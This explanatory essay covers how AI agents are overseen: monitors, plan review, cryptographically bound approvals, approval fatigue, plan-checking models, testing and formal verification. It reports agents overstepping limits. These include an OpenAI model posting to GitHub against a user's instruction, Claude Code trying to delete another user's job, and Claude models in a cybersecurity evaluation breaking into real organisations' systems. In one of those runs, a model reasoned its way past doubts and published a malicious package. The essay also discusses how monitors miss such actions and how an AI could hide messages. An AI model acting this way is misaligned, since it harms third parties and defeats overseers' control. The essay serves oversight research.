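The judge's answer is not guaranteed to be correct. In one test by Kamath and colleagues, a customer asked to return a camera, and DynaGuard let the agent open the order and disclose its details without first identifying the customer, even though the policy clearly required identification. DynaGuard also lowered the share of retail tasks completed correctly from 25.5% to 9.6%, which suggests that it blocked many legitimate calls. Its runs were the slowest of the four and needed almost 14 GB more memory than runs with no monitor. DynaGuard has only 8 billion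 parameters, so these results are weak evidence of what a larger judge could do.

A developer can use both kinds of monitor, with ordinary software checking identification, payment methods and the order of calls, and the judge handling only the questions that require interpretation. This keeps the judge's mistakes from affecting rules that software can enforce exactly.

### Judging a whole sequence

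A judge that sees one call at a time can approve each call in a series whose overall result nobody would approve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it followed a public project's instructions and also posted them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and begun to use it.

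OpenAI paused access to the model and, among other changes, added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's limits or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. If the user is available, false alarms disrupt the work less than they would if the monitor ended the run.

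OpenAI tested the change by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the model had permission to end in its computing environment, but the command timed out before it ran. The severity of that command depends partly on what else was running.

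OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates, but it says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. The replay used situations OpenAI already knew about, so it gives only limited evidence about new ones.

### Relying on a monitor alone

A monitor has the actual facts, and Agent-C enforced its formal rules without any plan. In He and colleagues' Soteria experiment, most of the improvement came from adding the monitor. These results might suggest that nobody needs to review a plan in advance if software will block every forbidden call.

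But a block can leave a task half done. Suppose a customer wants to replace reservation RES123 with a later flight. The monitor lets the agent cancel the reservation, then blocks the payment for the new flight because the card isn't in the customer's profile. Both decisions are correct, but the customer now has no seat, and the agent may not be able to get the old one back.

A better rule for the airline, such as "check the card before cancelling", would work, and a monitor could enforce it. But somebody has to think of this sequence of calls before writing the rule. A reviewer who reads "cancel, then book" in a plan can ask what happens if the booking fails, even if no rule covers that case.

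Harm can also build up from permitted calls. If the agent may issue a $50 certificate for a delayed flight, it could issue twelve of them, and each would pass a check on the amount alone. A monitor that keeps a running total can stop the agent at a limit, because staying within a total is a safety property. A reviewer reading a written plan can also notice a harmful combination that no rule forbids, such as GPT-5.4-mini's upgrade to business class followed by a cancellation. When the agent chooses each step as it goes, the reviewer has no such plan to read, and a monitor of the whole sequence may be the only way to catch such a combination.

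Missing rules are a problem for proofs as well as monitors, since Soteria uses the same specifications for both. Developers can reduce the problem by blocking everything the rules don't explicitly permit. The system then refuses an unforeseen call or asks the user about it, instead of letting it cause a side effect. Schneider notes that a stricter rule always enforces a weaker one, but it may also forbid acceptable runs, and the strictest rule forbids every run. A person reading the plan can sometimes judge a step the rules don't list, which allows the agent to do more without giving it open-ended permission.

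The monitor also has to detect every relevant call. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognises all the ways the agent could send a message. Schneider warns that finding them can require detailed knowledge of the system. This is fairly easy for the airline agent, which has a short list of tools, but much harder for an agent that can run any program on a computer.

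A reliable monitor changes what a reviewer should look for. If software will check that RES123 has no flown flights immediately before the cancellation, the reviewer doesn't need to search every branch for that check. They can focus instead on the order of the side effects, the total money the plan could move, and what the agent will do if the monitor blocks a call after the cancellation.

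## What a reviewer's approval covers

When a reviewer approves something, the software around the agent has to determine which later tool calls the approval covers. A reviewer can approve one exact call, a branching plan, or a class of future calls within limits. Developers can express each approval as a test on a proposed call c, given h, the history of calls and results so far:

| What the reviewer approves | The call c passes if | Airline example |
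|---|---|---|
| One exact call, c₀ | c = c₀, and c₀ hasn't already run | "cancel RES123" |
| A branching plan, π | c = π(h), the call that the plan makes after history h | the six-step cancellation plan |
| A class of calls within limits, L | c and h together satisfy L | "refunds of up to $500 each and $2,000 in total today" |

### A purchase that changes after approval

Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, gives an example in which these approvals have different results. An agent shows an employee a proposed purchase of replacement machinery, and she approves it. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. If she approved four pumps at $1,500 each for the plant in Leeds, and the revised order is for six for the plant in Hull, the cost rises from $6,000 to $9,000.

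| What the employee approved | Does it cover the revised order? |
|---|---|
| Four pumps for Leeds at $6,000 | No, because the quantity, cost and address have changed |
| A plan to order four pumps for Leeds if they are in stock, and otherwise ask | No, because no branch deals with a revised order |
| A plan to read the spreadsheet just before buying, order what it lists if the cost is at most $10,000 and the address is a company site, and otherwise ask | Yes, if Hull is a company site |
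| Any order from this supplier to a company site this week, up to $10,000 each | Yes, if Hull is a company site |

Approval of the exact order still covers the original purchase. If the agent ignores the new spreadsheet and orders four pumps for Leeds, the call passes the test even though the company no longer wants them there. The agent should therefore go back to the employee when it learns something that undermines the reason for an approved call. Developers can make it reread the spreadsheet before buying, but then the employee is approving a small branching plan.

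Approval of the plan that copies the order from the spreadsheet covers the revision, because the employee approved a source and some limits rather than a quantity. It also lets anyone who can edit the spreadsheet decide what the company buys, up to $10,000.

The class approval covers both the original order and the revised one. The agent could place both and spend $15,000, since each order is under the limit. A total limit of $10,000 would block whichever order came second.

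### Tying an approval to what the screen showed

Tsipursky argues that software should tie an approval to the transaction details the person saw. If the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions change materially, the software should cancel the approval and ask again. A face scan can't replace this check, because it only identifies the person who approved.

Developers can bind an approval with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that software computes from a record. Any change to the record almost certainly changes the code. The process could work as follows:

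1. Ordinary software writes the proposed call as a record with the supplier, items, quantity, cost, address and payment account.
2. The software builds the approval screen from this record.
3. When the employee approves, the software stores the record's fingerprint with her identity and an expiry time.
4. Just before the call runs, the software computes the fingerprint again. It lets the call through only if the codes match and the approval is unexpired and unused.

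The approval screen has to be generated from the record because the agent's own description could be wrong. If the agent wrote "four pumps" above a call that orders six, the employee would approve a transaction she had never seen, and the fingerprints would still match. Tsipursky wants the screen to show the recipient, the exact change, the records it affects, the money or data involved and the consequences. The employee should also be able to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority.

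A fingerprint of the whole record changes with any edit, so correcting a spelling mistake in the delivery note would require a new approval. Developers can instead compute the fingerprint from selected fields, but they need to choose them carefully. If they used only the four fields that Tsipursky lists and the supplier cut the price to $1,000 per pump, the agent could order six pumps instead of four without a new approval, because the total would still be $6,000.

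An approval also needs a time limit. Tsipursky prefers a five-minute permission for one narrow action over one that lasts all afternoon. He says that approval of one payment shouldn't carry over to the next just because the employee is still logged in. A short limit leaves less time for the facts behind the approval to change.

For a branching plan, the software can store a fingerprint of the plan, run only that version, and separately check the values the agent fills in later. A class approval has no single transaction to fingerprint, so the software has to check the limits and running totals at every call.

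### Approvals that cover too much

Users often give agents instructions whose limits are unclear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to cancel "my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. The user had approved cancelling one job but hadn't said which.

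Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier wrongly allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Approval of one action also doesn't automatically cover a similar one later.

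A precisely worded permission can still be too broad. Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. In Anthropic's breakdown, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed something almost equivalent, such as any Python program. A Python program can delete files or send data to strangers, so a rule that allows any of them sets almost no limits. Auto mode ignores these broad rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a program that tidies code.

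### Prompts that people stop reading

With manual approval, Claude Code asks users before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It blames approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were harmless.

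For an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

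Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it gives no false-alarm rates for this experiment. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The low stakes can't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because they were the same throughout the session. Part of the drop could still come from differences between the testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few.

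Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this rises to more than 40% for users who have reached 750 sessions, and that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to watching the run and stepping in, which may be too late if an action is irreversible. However, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, cautions that some users may simply be changing a default setting that doesn't suit them.

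Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, but they also reject plans because they want more detail or prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many faulty plans they catch.

### People who reviewed and edited plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared people's trust in plans with the plans' quality. Its 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

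Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action during the run, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table first shows the percentage of participants who trusted each plan, in the two groups that could not edit it. It then shows how often each group got the right result, also as a percentage.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Right result: no involvement | Edited the plan | Oversaw the run | Did both |
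|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 80–89 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card | flawed | 79–89 | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 90–97 | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Set alarms | correct | 94–97 | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Book flights | correct | 84–87 | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 81 | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |

On average, 87% of the participants who couldn't edit trusted the flawed plans, the same share that trusted the correct ones. This is partly because the researchers counted a plan as flawed unless it earned the top score on a five-point scale. The credit card plan scored lower but usually worked. However, the currency plan never worked without editing, and at least 80% of these participants still trusted it.

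The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could make only one call per step, so it skipped one. People who only oversaw the run couldn't add a step to fix this. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent that mistake, but overseeing the run raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

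Editing also lowered the average quality of all three correct plans and of the TV repair plan. On the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not oversee the run. Taking part in the run helped more consistently, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the trip. Overall, the groups' success rates didn't differ significantly. People who took part in planning and execution reported a heavier mental load, and neither kind of involvement made people's trust more accurate.

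One participant explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." He, Demartini and Gadiraju similarly suggest that a clear, logical layout made flawed plans look trustworthy. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and newer models probably write fewer flawed plans. But people may find it harder to stay alert for rare mistakes, and better writing could make the remaining ones more convincing.

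### Models that check plans

Developers can also have a model read each plan before it runs. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, trained a small model called Safiron to do this. To create training data, they had a language model write harmless plans and then insert risks by changing one step, replacing several, diverting the plan to a harmful ending, or replacing the middle while keeping the original last step. Safiron learned from about 20,000 examples to label a plan as harmless or risky, name the type of risk and explain its answer.

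Huang and colleagues tested Safiron on Pre-Exec Bench, a set of 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. Eight open models generated these plans, and human reviewers checked them. The researchers report overall accuracy, a, and the share of risky plans that each model detected, d. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless plans that a model wrongly flags, which follows from the other two figures:

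f = 1 − (1,672a − 671d) / 1,001.

| Model reviewing the plan | Risky plans detected | Accuracy | False alarms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 97.3% | 94.9% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 42.5% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 60.6% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.3% | 62.3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.2% | 65.2% | 31% |

GPT-5's detection rate is misleading on its own, because flagging every plan would give an accuracy of 40.1% and GPT-5's accuracy was only slightly higher. Safiron separated the two kinds of plan well, but it had trained on the same four kinds of alteration that the benchmark uses. One of the eight models that wrote the benchmark's plans had also generated Safiron's training data. Agents' own mistakes may look different from risks that a model deliberately inserted.

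Even a 7% false-alarm rate is a problem when risky plans are rare. If 1 plan in 100 is risky, then in 10,000 plans Safiron would raise about 97 correct alarms and more than 600 false ones. A person who had to check them all could develop approval fatigue again.

Safiron's results also don't show whether it can review a branching plan. Each plan in the benchmark is a list of calls without guards, and *StepGuard* (2026) points out that Safiron's training data doesn't model actions and observations step by step. Safiron might detect that a cancellation plan never checks for flights already flown, but Huang and colleagues didn't test whether it can find one bad branch among 40.

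Model reviewers have particular trouble with dangers that depend on the current state of the agent's environment. In *OSGuard*, a 2026 benchmark for computer-use agents, the best model judged 79.9% of individual proposed actions correctly but did much worse on actions from full runs with added hazards. Without a reviewer, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. *OSGuard* reports that adding the reviewer reduced unsafe completions only modestly and didn't increase safe ones.

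A model can also critique plans and send them back for improvement. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested teams with a planner, a verifier and an executor. The verifier checks whether the plan is complete, whether the executor can carry it out, and whether the steps depend on each other correctly. If it finds a defect, the planner revises the plan, up to twice. The verifier approves the plan unless it finds a concrete defect, because models asked to correct themselves tend to report problems that don't exist.

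These are the results on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor:

| Planner | Verifier | Tasks completed correctly | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 74.5% | $0.043 |
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 75.3% | $0.050 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | $0.070 |

GPT-5.4 also scored 80.4% as the planner without a verifier, so checking its own plans did not raise its score. Having the weaker planner, GLM-5.1, check them reduced the score to 75.3%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth using only if it could have written a better plan than the planner did. A poor verifier may cause the planner to change good steps, much as participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study damaged correct plans by editing them.

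Jiang and colleagues report task accuracy but not how many defects the verifier caught or how often it objected wrongly. Approving by default makes sense when the aim is to finish more tasks. If a missed defect could send money to the wrong account, developers might prefer a stricter verifier and accept some unnecessary revisions.

### One decision or many

Plan review can replace dozens of prompts with one decision. This may help, since testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. But the experiment did not compare 50 prompts with one plan containing the same 50 actions, and a reviewer might skim the plan. Developers can also reduce the number of prompts by having a classifier handle routine actions and asking a person only about the most serious ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to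 production systems.

Another argument for plan review is that misunderstandings are easiest to correct early. If the agent's plan had named the job it intended to delete, the user could have corrected it before any harm occurred. The currency task supports this argument, because only people who could edit the plan could restore the missing transaction. However, the advantage was larger than it would otherwise have been because the interface didn't let people add steps during the run. Some preferences also become clear only when the agent finds the options, as in the trip to Japan. An early review can confirm that the user wants a hotel under a certain price, but the user may still want to see the hotel before the agent books it.

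The case against plan review starts with people's trust in plausible plans, which He, Demartini and Gadiraju measured directly. The plans in their study were linear, so it doesn't show how much harder branching plans are to review. Programs as long as CaMeL-NOVA's are probably difficult to review, but their length alone doesn't show how many mistakes a reader would miss.

With a plan that long, reviewers will probably rely on a summary. The summary "Check the rules, then cancel and refund" accurately describes the six-step plan for RES123, but it would also describe a plan that sends the refund again whenever the payment tool times out. A reviewer who saw only the summary could approve a second payment without knowing that the plan allowed it.

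Software can reduce this risk by building the summary from the plan itself. It can list every call with a side effect, the guard that leads to it, the most money it can move, and what happens under each "otherwise". The second refund would then have its own line. But the list can still be long, and a reviewer may skip an important line.

Tsipursky suggests testing an approval process by having an agent quietly change a term of a purchase and seeing whether employees notice. Researchers could hide a harmful branch in some plans and compare how often reviewers notice it when they read the full plan and when they read a summary. They would also need sound plans, to count how often each group rejected one. No published experiment from 2026 seems to have made this comparison.

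## Verifying the agent before deployment

Developers who verify an agent before deployment try to show that it will act acceptably in every run. If an airline already knew that its agent never pays anyone twice, for example, a reviewer wouldn't have to search every cancellation plan for a second refund.

This is a much larger claim than the one a plan reviewer makes. To approve a plan for RES123, a reviewer has to show that it works for every set of observations o that the tools could return. To verify the agent, developers have to show the same for every request q that any customer might make:

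for every q and every o, the agent's run on (q, o) is acceptable.

Developers can test the agent on a sample of requests and records, which uses the real model but covers almost none of the possible pairs of request and records. They can also prove that the software around the model blocks certain calls. This proof covers every pair, but only the behaviour the software controls. The most ambitious option is to try to prove that whatever the model chooses to do will have acceptable effects in the world.

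### What clean test runs show

Suppose the agent fails in a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n test runs are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

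After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate may still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 failures in 10,000 uses. After a perfect score on the 50 airline tasks, it may still be as high as about 6%. To lower this limit to one in a million, the airline would need three million clean runs. These would cost $960,000 at $0.32 each, the average cost of an unprotected run with Claude Opus 4.6 in the Soteria study. The airline would have to pay again whenever it changed the model, because the old runs tested only the old agent.

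The formula also fails if developers find a mistake, fix it and rerun the same 1,000 cases. They have then adjusted the agent to those cases, so a rerun without mistakes is weaker evidence of how it will perform on new ones.

Even a valid test result bounds only the average failure rate over the mix of cases tested. Suppose one request in 2,000 comes from the executor of a customer who has died, and the agent gets every such request wrong. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen requests has a 61% chance of including none of these. Ordinary customers would rarely run into the problem, but a fraudster who discovered it could pose as an executor every time.

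*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper arguing for stronger guarantees than testing can give, stresses this difference between random and deliberate inputs. Its example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

### When tests don't resemble use

The 3/n limit applies to real customers only if the test cases resemble theirs. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without anyone having to intervene. They reason that its failure rate in the same conditions is probably less than one per million miles, though the limit at 95% confidence would be three per million. But the car itself may change those conditions if other drivers learn that it always gives way and start to cut in front of it. Similarly, the airline's customers could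 learn which explanations get a refund.

Testers can also be wrong about the test they are running. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the findings of the company's July review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The runs that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine on a network and retrieve hidden text. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. In six runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

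| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | attacked a company whose website had the fictional target's name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | published a malicious Python package, which ran on 15 real systems | considered that the internet might be real, then talked itself out of it |
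| An internal research model (one run) | scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities for its secure connections and the systems gave the year as 2026.

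Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since the models were doing the exercise and were mistaken about where they were. It still thinks Mythos 5 went too far to get the package published. Anthropic notes that only the newest of the three models stopped on its own, but cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

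Test results are hard to rely on here because, until the review, the testers shared the false belief that the runs took place in a sealed environment. The six failures were also so rare that someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 96% chance of seeing none of them. Four of the six came from the same exercise and involved the same coincidence of names, so the runs weren't independent, and the 3/n formula requires independence.

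Anthropic also ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring it adds for release, to measure what the models themselves could do. It believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Testing a model without its safeguards can therefore make the released product look worse than it is. Tests can also make a product look better than it is, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

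A plan review might not have prevented the incidents. A reviewer who saw "publish a package on the public registry" beforehand could have asked whether the registry was real, but one who believed that the machine was offline would probably have approved the step. Cutting the network connection would have prevented the incidents whatever the model, the testers or the reviewer believed.

### Proving things about programs

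A proof can cover cases that nobody thought to test, but Rice's theorem, proved by Henry Gordon Rice in 1951, seems to rule out proofs about agents. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends on what a program does and not on how its code is written. For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

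No checker can decide for every program whether it will eventually issue a refund. If one could, we could use it to determine whether any program P without access to the refund tool ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs P and then refunds $1, and use the checker on that. The new program issues a refund exactly when P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for all programs whether they finish.

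The theorem still allows a lot of verification. A developer may be able to prove that one particular program never issues a refund, and the proof is easy if the program contains no refund call. A checker can also avoid the problem if it is allowed to answer "don't know" or to reject some good programs along with the bad ones. Developers can also write programs in a form that is easy to check. Soteria bans loops from plans for this reason.

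The number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle to verifying a language model than Rice's theorem. A model with a limited input length, in a program with a turn limit, can receive only finitely many inputs, so in principle a checker could try them all. But if the model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs just ten pieces long. Developers would also need a formal definition of a good reply to each input.

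Developers can much more easily prove something about the ordinary software around the model. If the refund program compares every amount with the ticket price and rejects anything higher, they can prove that no single refund will exceed the ticket price, whatever the model proposes. People have verified much larger programs, such as seL4, the core of an operating system.

Such a proof covers only the software. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard programs wouldn't fail because of their own bugs, but this didn't prove that the landing would succeed or that the computer's transistors would work. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Since about half of all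 Mars missions have failed, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that reach beyond the software to its effects. They use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are.
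- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is a program that produces a guarantee, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how an agent's outputs relate to its inputs. It can check the rule "The agent never cancels a reservation after the flown check returns false", but not "The agent never leaves a customer stranded at an airport", because that depends on what happens to the customer after a cancellation. Soteria has small versions of all three components: tool contracts that describe the world, formal rules that describe acceptable behaviour, and Dafny as the verifier.

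The verifier may prove that the system will never break the specification, or that the probability of breaking it is below some limit. A weaker verifier gives an estimate that becomes more accurate the longer the verifier runs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing scores 1 or 2, and they think strong guarantees need at least an 8.

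"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5. A simulator trained on data that its developer can't inspect scores 1. A model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited scores 3, and one proved consistent with the laws of physics scores 4. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Developers can sometimes calculate how much an imperfect world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 99.5% for the five airline calls, 90.5% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. An agent that works by itself for days would need a far more accurate world model than the airline agent.

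People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the specification to hold in each case, without trying to predict what the person will do. The airline's customer can answer yes, answer no or say nothing, and the verifier checks all three. This works for a short list, but it is much less clear how anyone could list the ways a customer might misunderstand the agent's advice.

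### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson thinks strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term. A proof is about symbols, and the symbols describe the world only approximately. Developers of self-driving cars have spent large sums and use formal methods, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers can calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, but Dickson points out that the result is still an estimate.

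Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to argue the opposite. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Both uses of the example are fair, because theory made bridges much safer without making any of them certain to stand. The dispute is therefore partly about how much certainty "guarantee" implies.

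Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson online, objects that the approach never depended on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, adds that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting whether it will be 20 or 30. Engineers call a model a sound over-approximation if it allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps for some things that couldn't. Anything proved safe in such a model is also safe in reality.

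However, the verifier also rejects some harmless actions. Suppose the airline models its payment tool so that a refund may have gone through even if the tool timed out. The verifier will then reject any plan that simply repeats a timed-out refund, although in most cases the first refund failed and repeating it would be harmless.

Dickson and his critics disagree most sharply over biology. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA-making machines that provably can't produce certain pathogens. Dickson replies that to know whether a new virus harms people, one would have to simulate years of its behavior inside a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The simulation would also need a starting point, and mapping a millionth of one human brain took a team at Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

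Ammann thinks a cruder model would be enough to show that a virus can't infect people. It would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check that no pair lets the virus in. This test would also ban some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds considers proposals of this sort wildly beyond current science, and Ammann agrees that the full version is too hard for now. Dickson's argument about simulating bodies doesn't apply to the more modest goal of a machine that refuses a fixed list of known sequences, but such a machine wouldn't protect against a new virus.

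Most of these objections matter less for an agent that works only with software. The airline controls the programs and records in its reservation system, so developers can describe exactly what a cancellation does to them. The objections matter again when the specification mentions the customer's losses, or when the agent gives advice in conversation. Ammann doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She considers it more suitable for electrical grids and supply chains.

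### Errors in the model, and proofs about the wrong machine

Since any world model may be wrong, Ammann would have software monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup if events depart from the model's predictions. The system is guaranteed to be safe only if the model is right, so a monitor that tests the model makes the guarantee more useful. A reader's comment on her essay objects that such monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, but it does show that the word "guarantee" can mislead people who miss the condition.

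Backups can also make the proof easier. In a design that Ammann describes, an advanced controller runs the system while a simple, cautious one stands by. The verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still take over and bring the system to safety, rather than prove that the advanced one will always be safe. At the airline, the cautious controller could be a short program that completes any unfinished refund and transfers the customer to a human. Looking up RES123 passes the test easily. Cancelling it passes only if the short program could still pay the refund, so the verifier would have to check that the payment tool is working before allowing the cancellation.

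This design would help with long runs, for which (1 − ε)ⁿ becomes small. However, it requires a safe state to return to, and there is no such state once an agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger.

Even a correct proof may describe a different system from the one in use. Dickson points out that the user of an online AI product can't tell whether the system that answers is the one in the proof. Test results have the same problem. If the airline rents its model from another company, and that company updates it without telling the airline, the 1,000 clean runs tested a model that no longer answers the airline's customers. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates that tie a proof to one system, along with hardware that reveals tampering. The airline would learn from the certificates when the model had changed, and would then have to repeat its tests.

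### Whether AI will make proofs cheap

Writing world models and specifications by hand is slow. Ammann expects AI systems to draft them for experts to audit, and to prove theorems much faster than people can. She reports that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in about a year.

Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He is doubtful about the earlier steps, where people have to describe the world and decide what counts as harm. He argues that expert scientists have spent millions of hours on the relevant models without coming close to what is needed, so adding AI systems that only match human experts may not be enough. He also argues that by the time much more capable systems could do the job, the dangers would already be here.

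Work from 2026 partly supports each of them. In the Soteria study, people needed only a few hours per domain to correct the contracts and rules a language model had drafted, so people can build useful formal models of business software without superhuman AI. But specification was still the weak point, as the airline's loose insurance rule showed. Nobody in that study tried to model the physical threats Dickson had in mind.

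The critics don't reject formal methods altogether. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for research on AI safety. Fewer bugs in a payment system would make it harder for an agent, or someone who had taken control of one, to misuse the system, but wouldn't improve the agent's choice of payments.

In another comment on Ammann's essay, a reader asks how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI system from exploiting it. Ammann had proposed limiting the system to tasks with a provably correct and unique answer, so that it couldn't hide messages in its choice between several correct answers. The reader also asks how much valuable work would remain under that limit. Once the facts are known, the decision to cancel, decline or transfer RES123 has a single right answer, but there is more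 than one correct way to word the reply to the customer.

### What developers claim

Developers have begun to write safety cases for agents, though they rarely claim to have proved an agent safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did.

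A safety case can combine tests and proofs. For the airline agent, the main claim might be that no more than one customer in 100,000 will receive a refund they aren't owed. Tests might support a claim that the agent proposes such a refund in at most one run in 1,000. Other tests might show that the monitor misses at most one bad refund in 100. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the combined rate is at most one in 100,000, as required.

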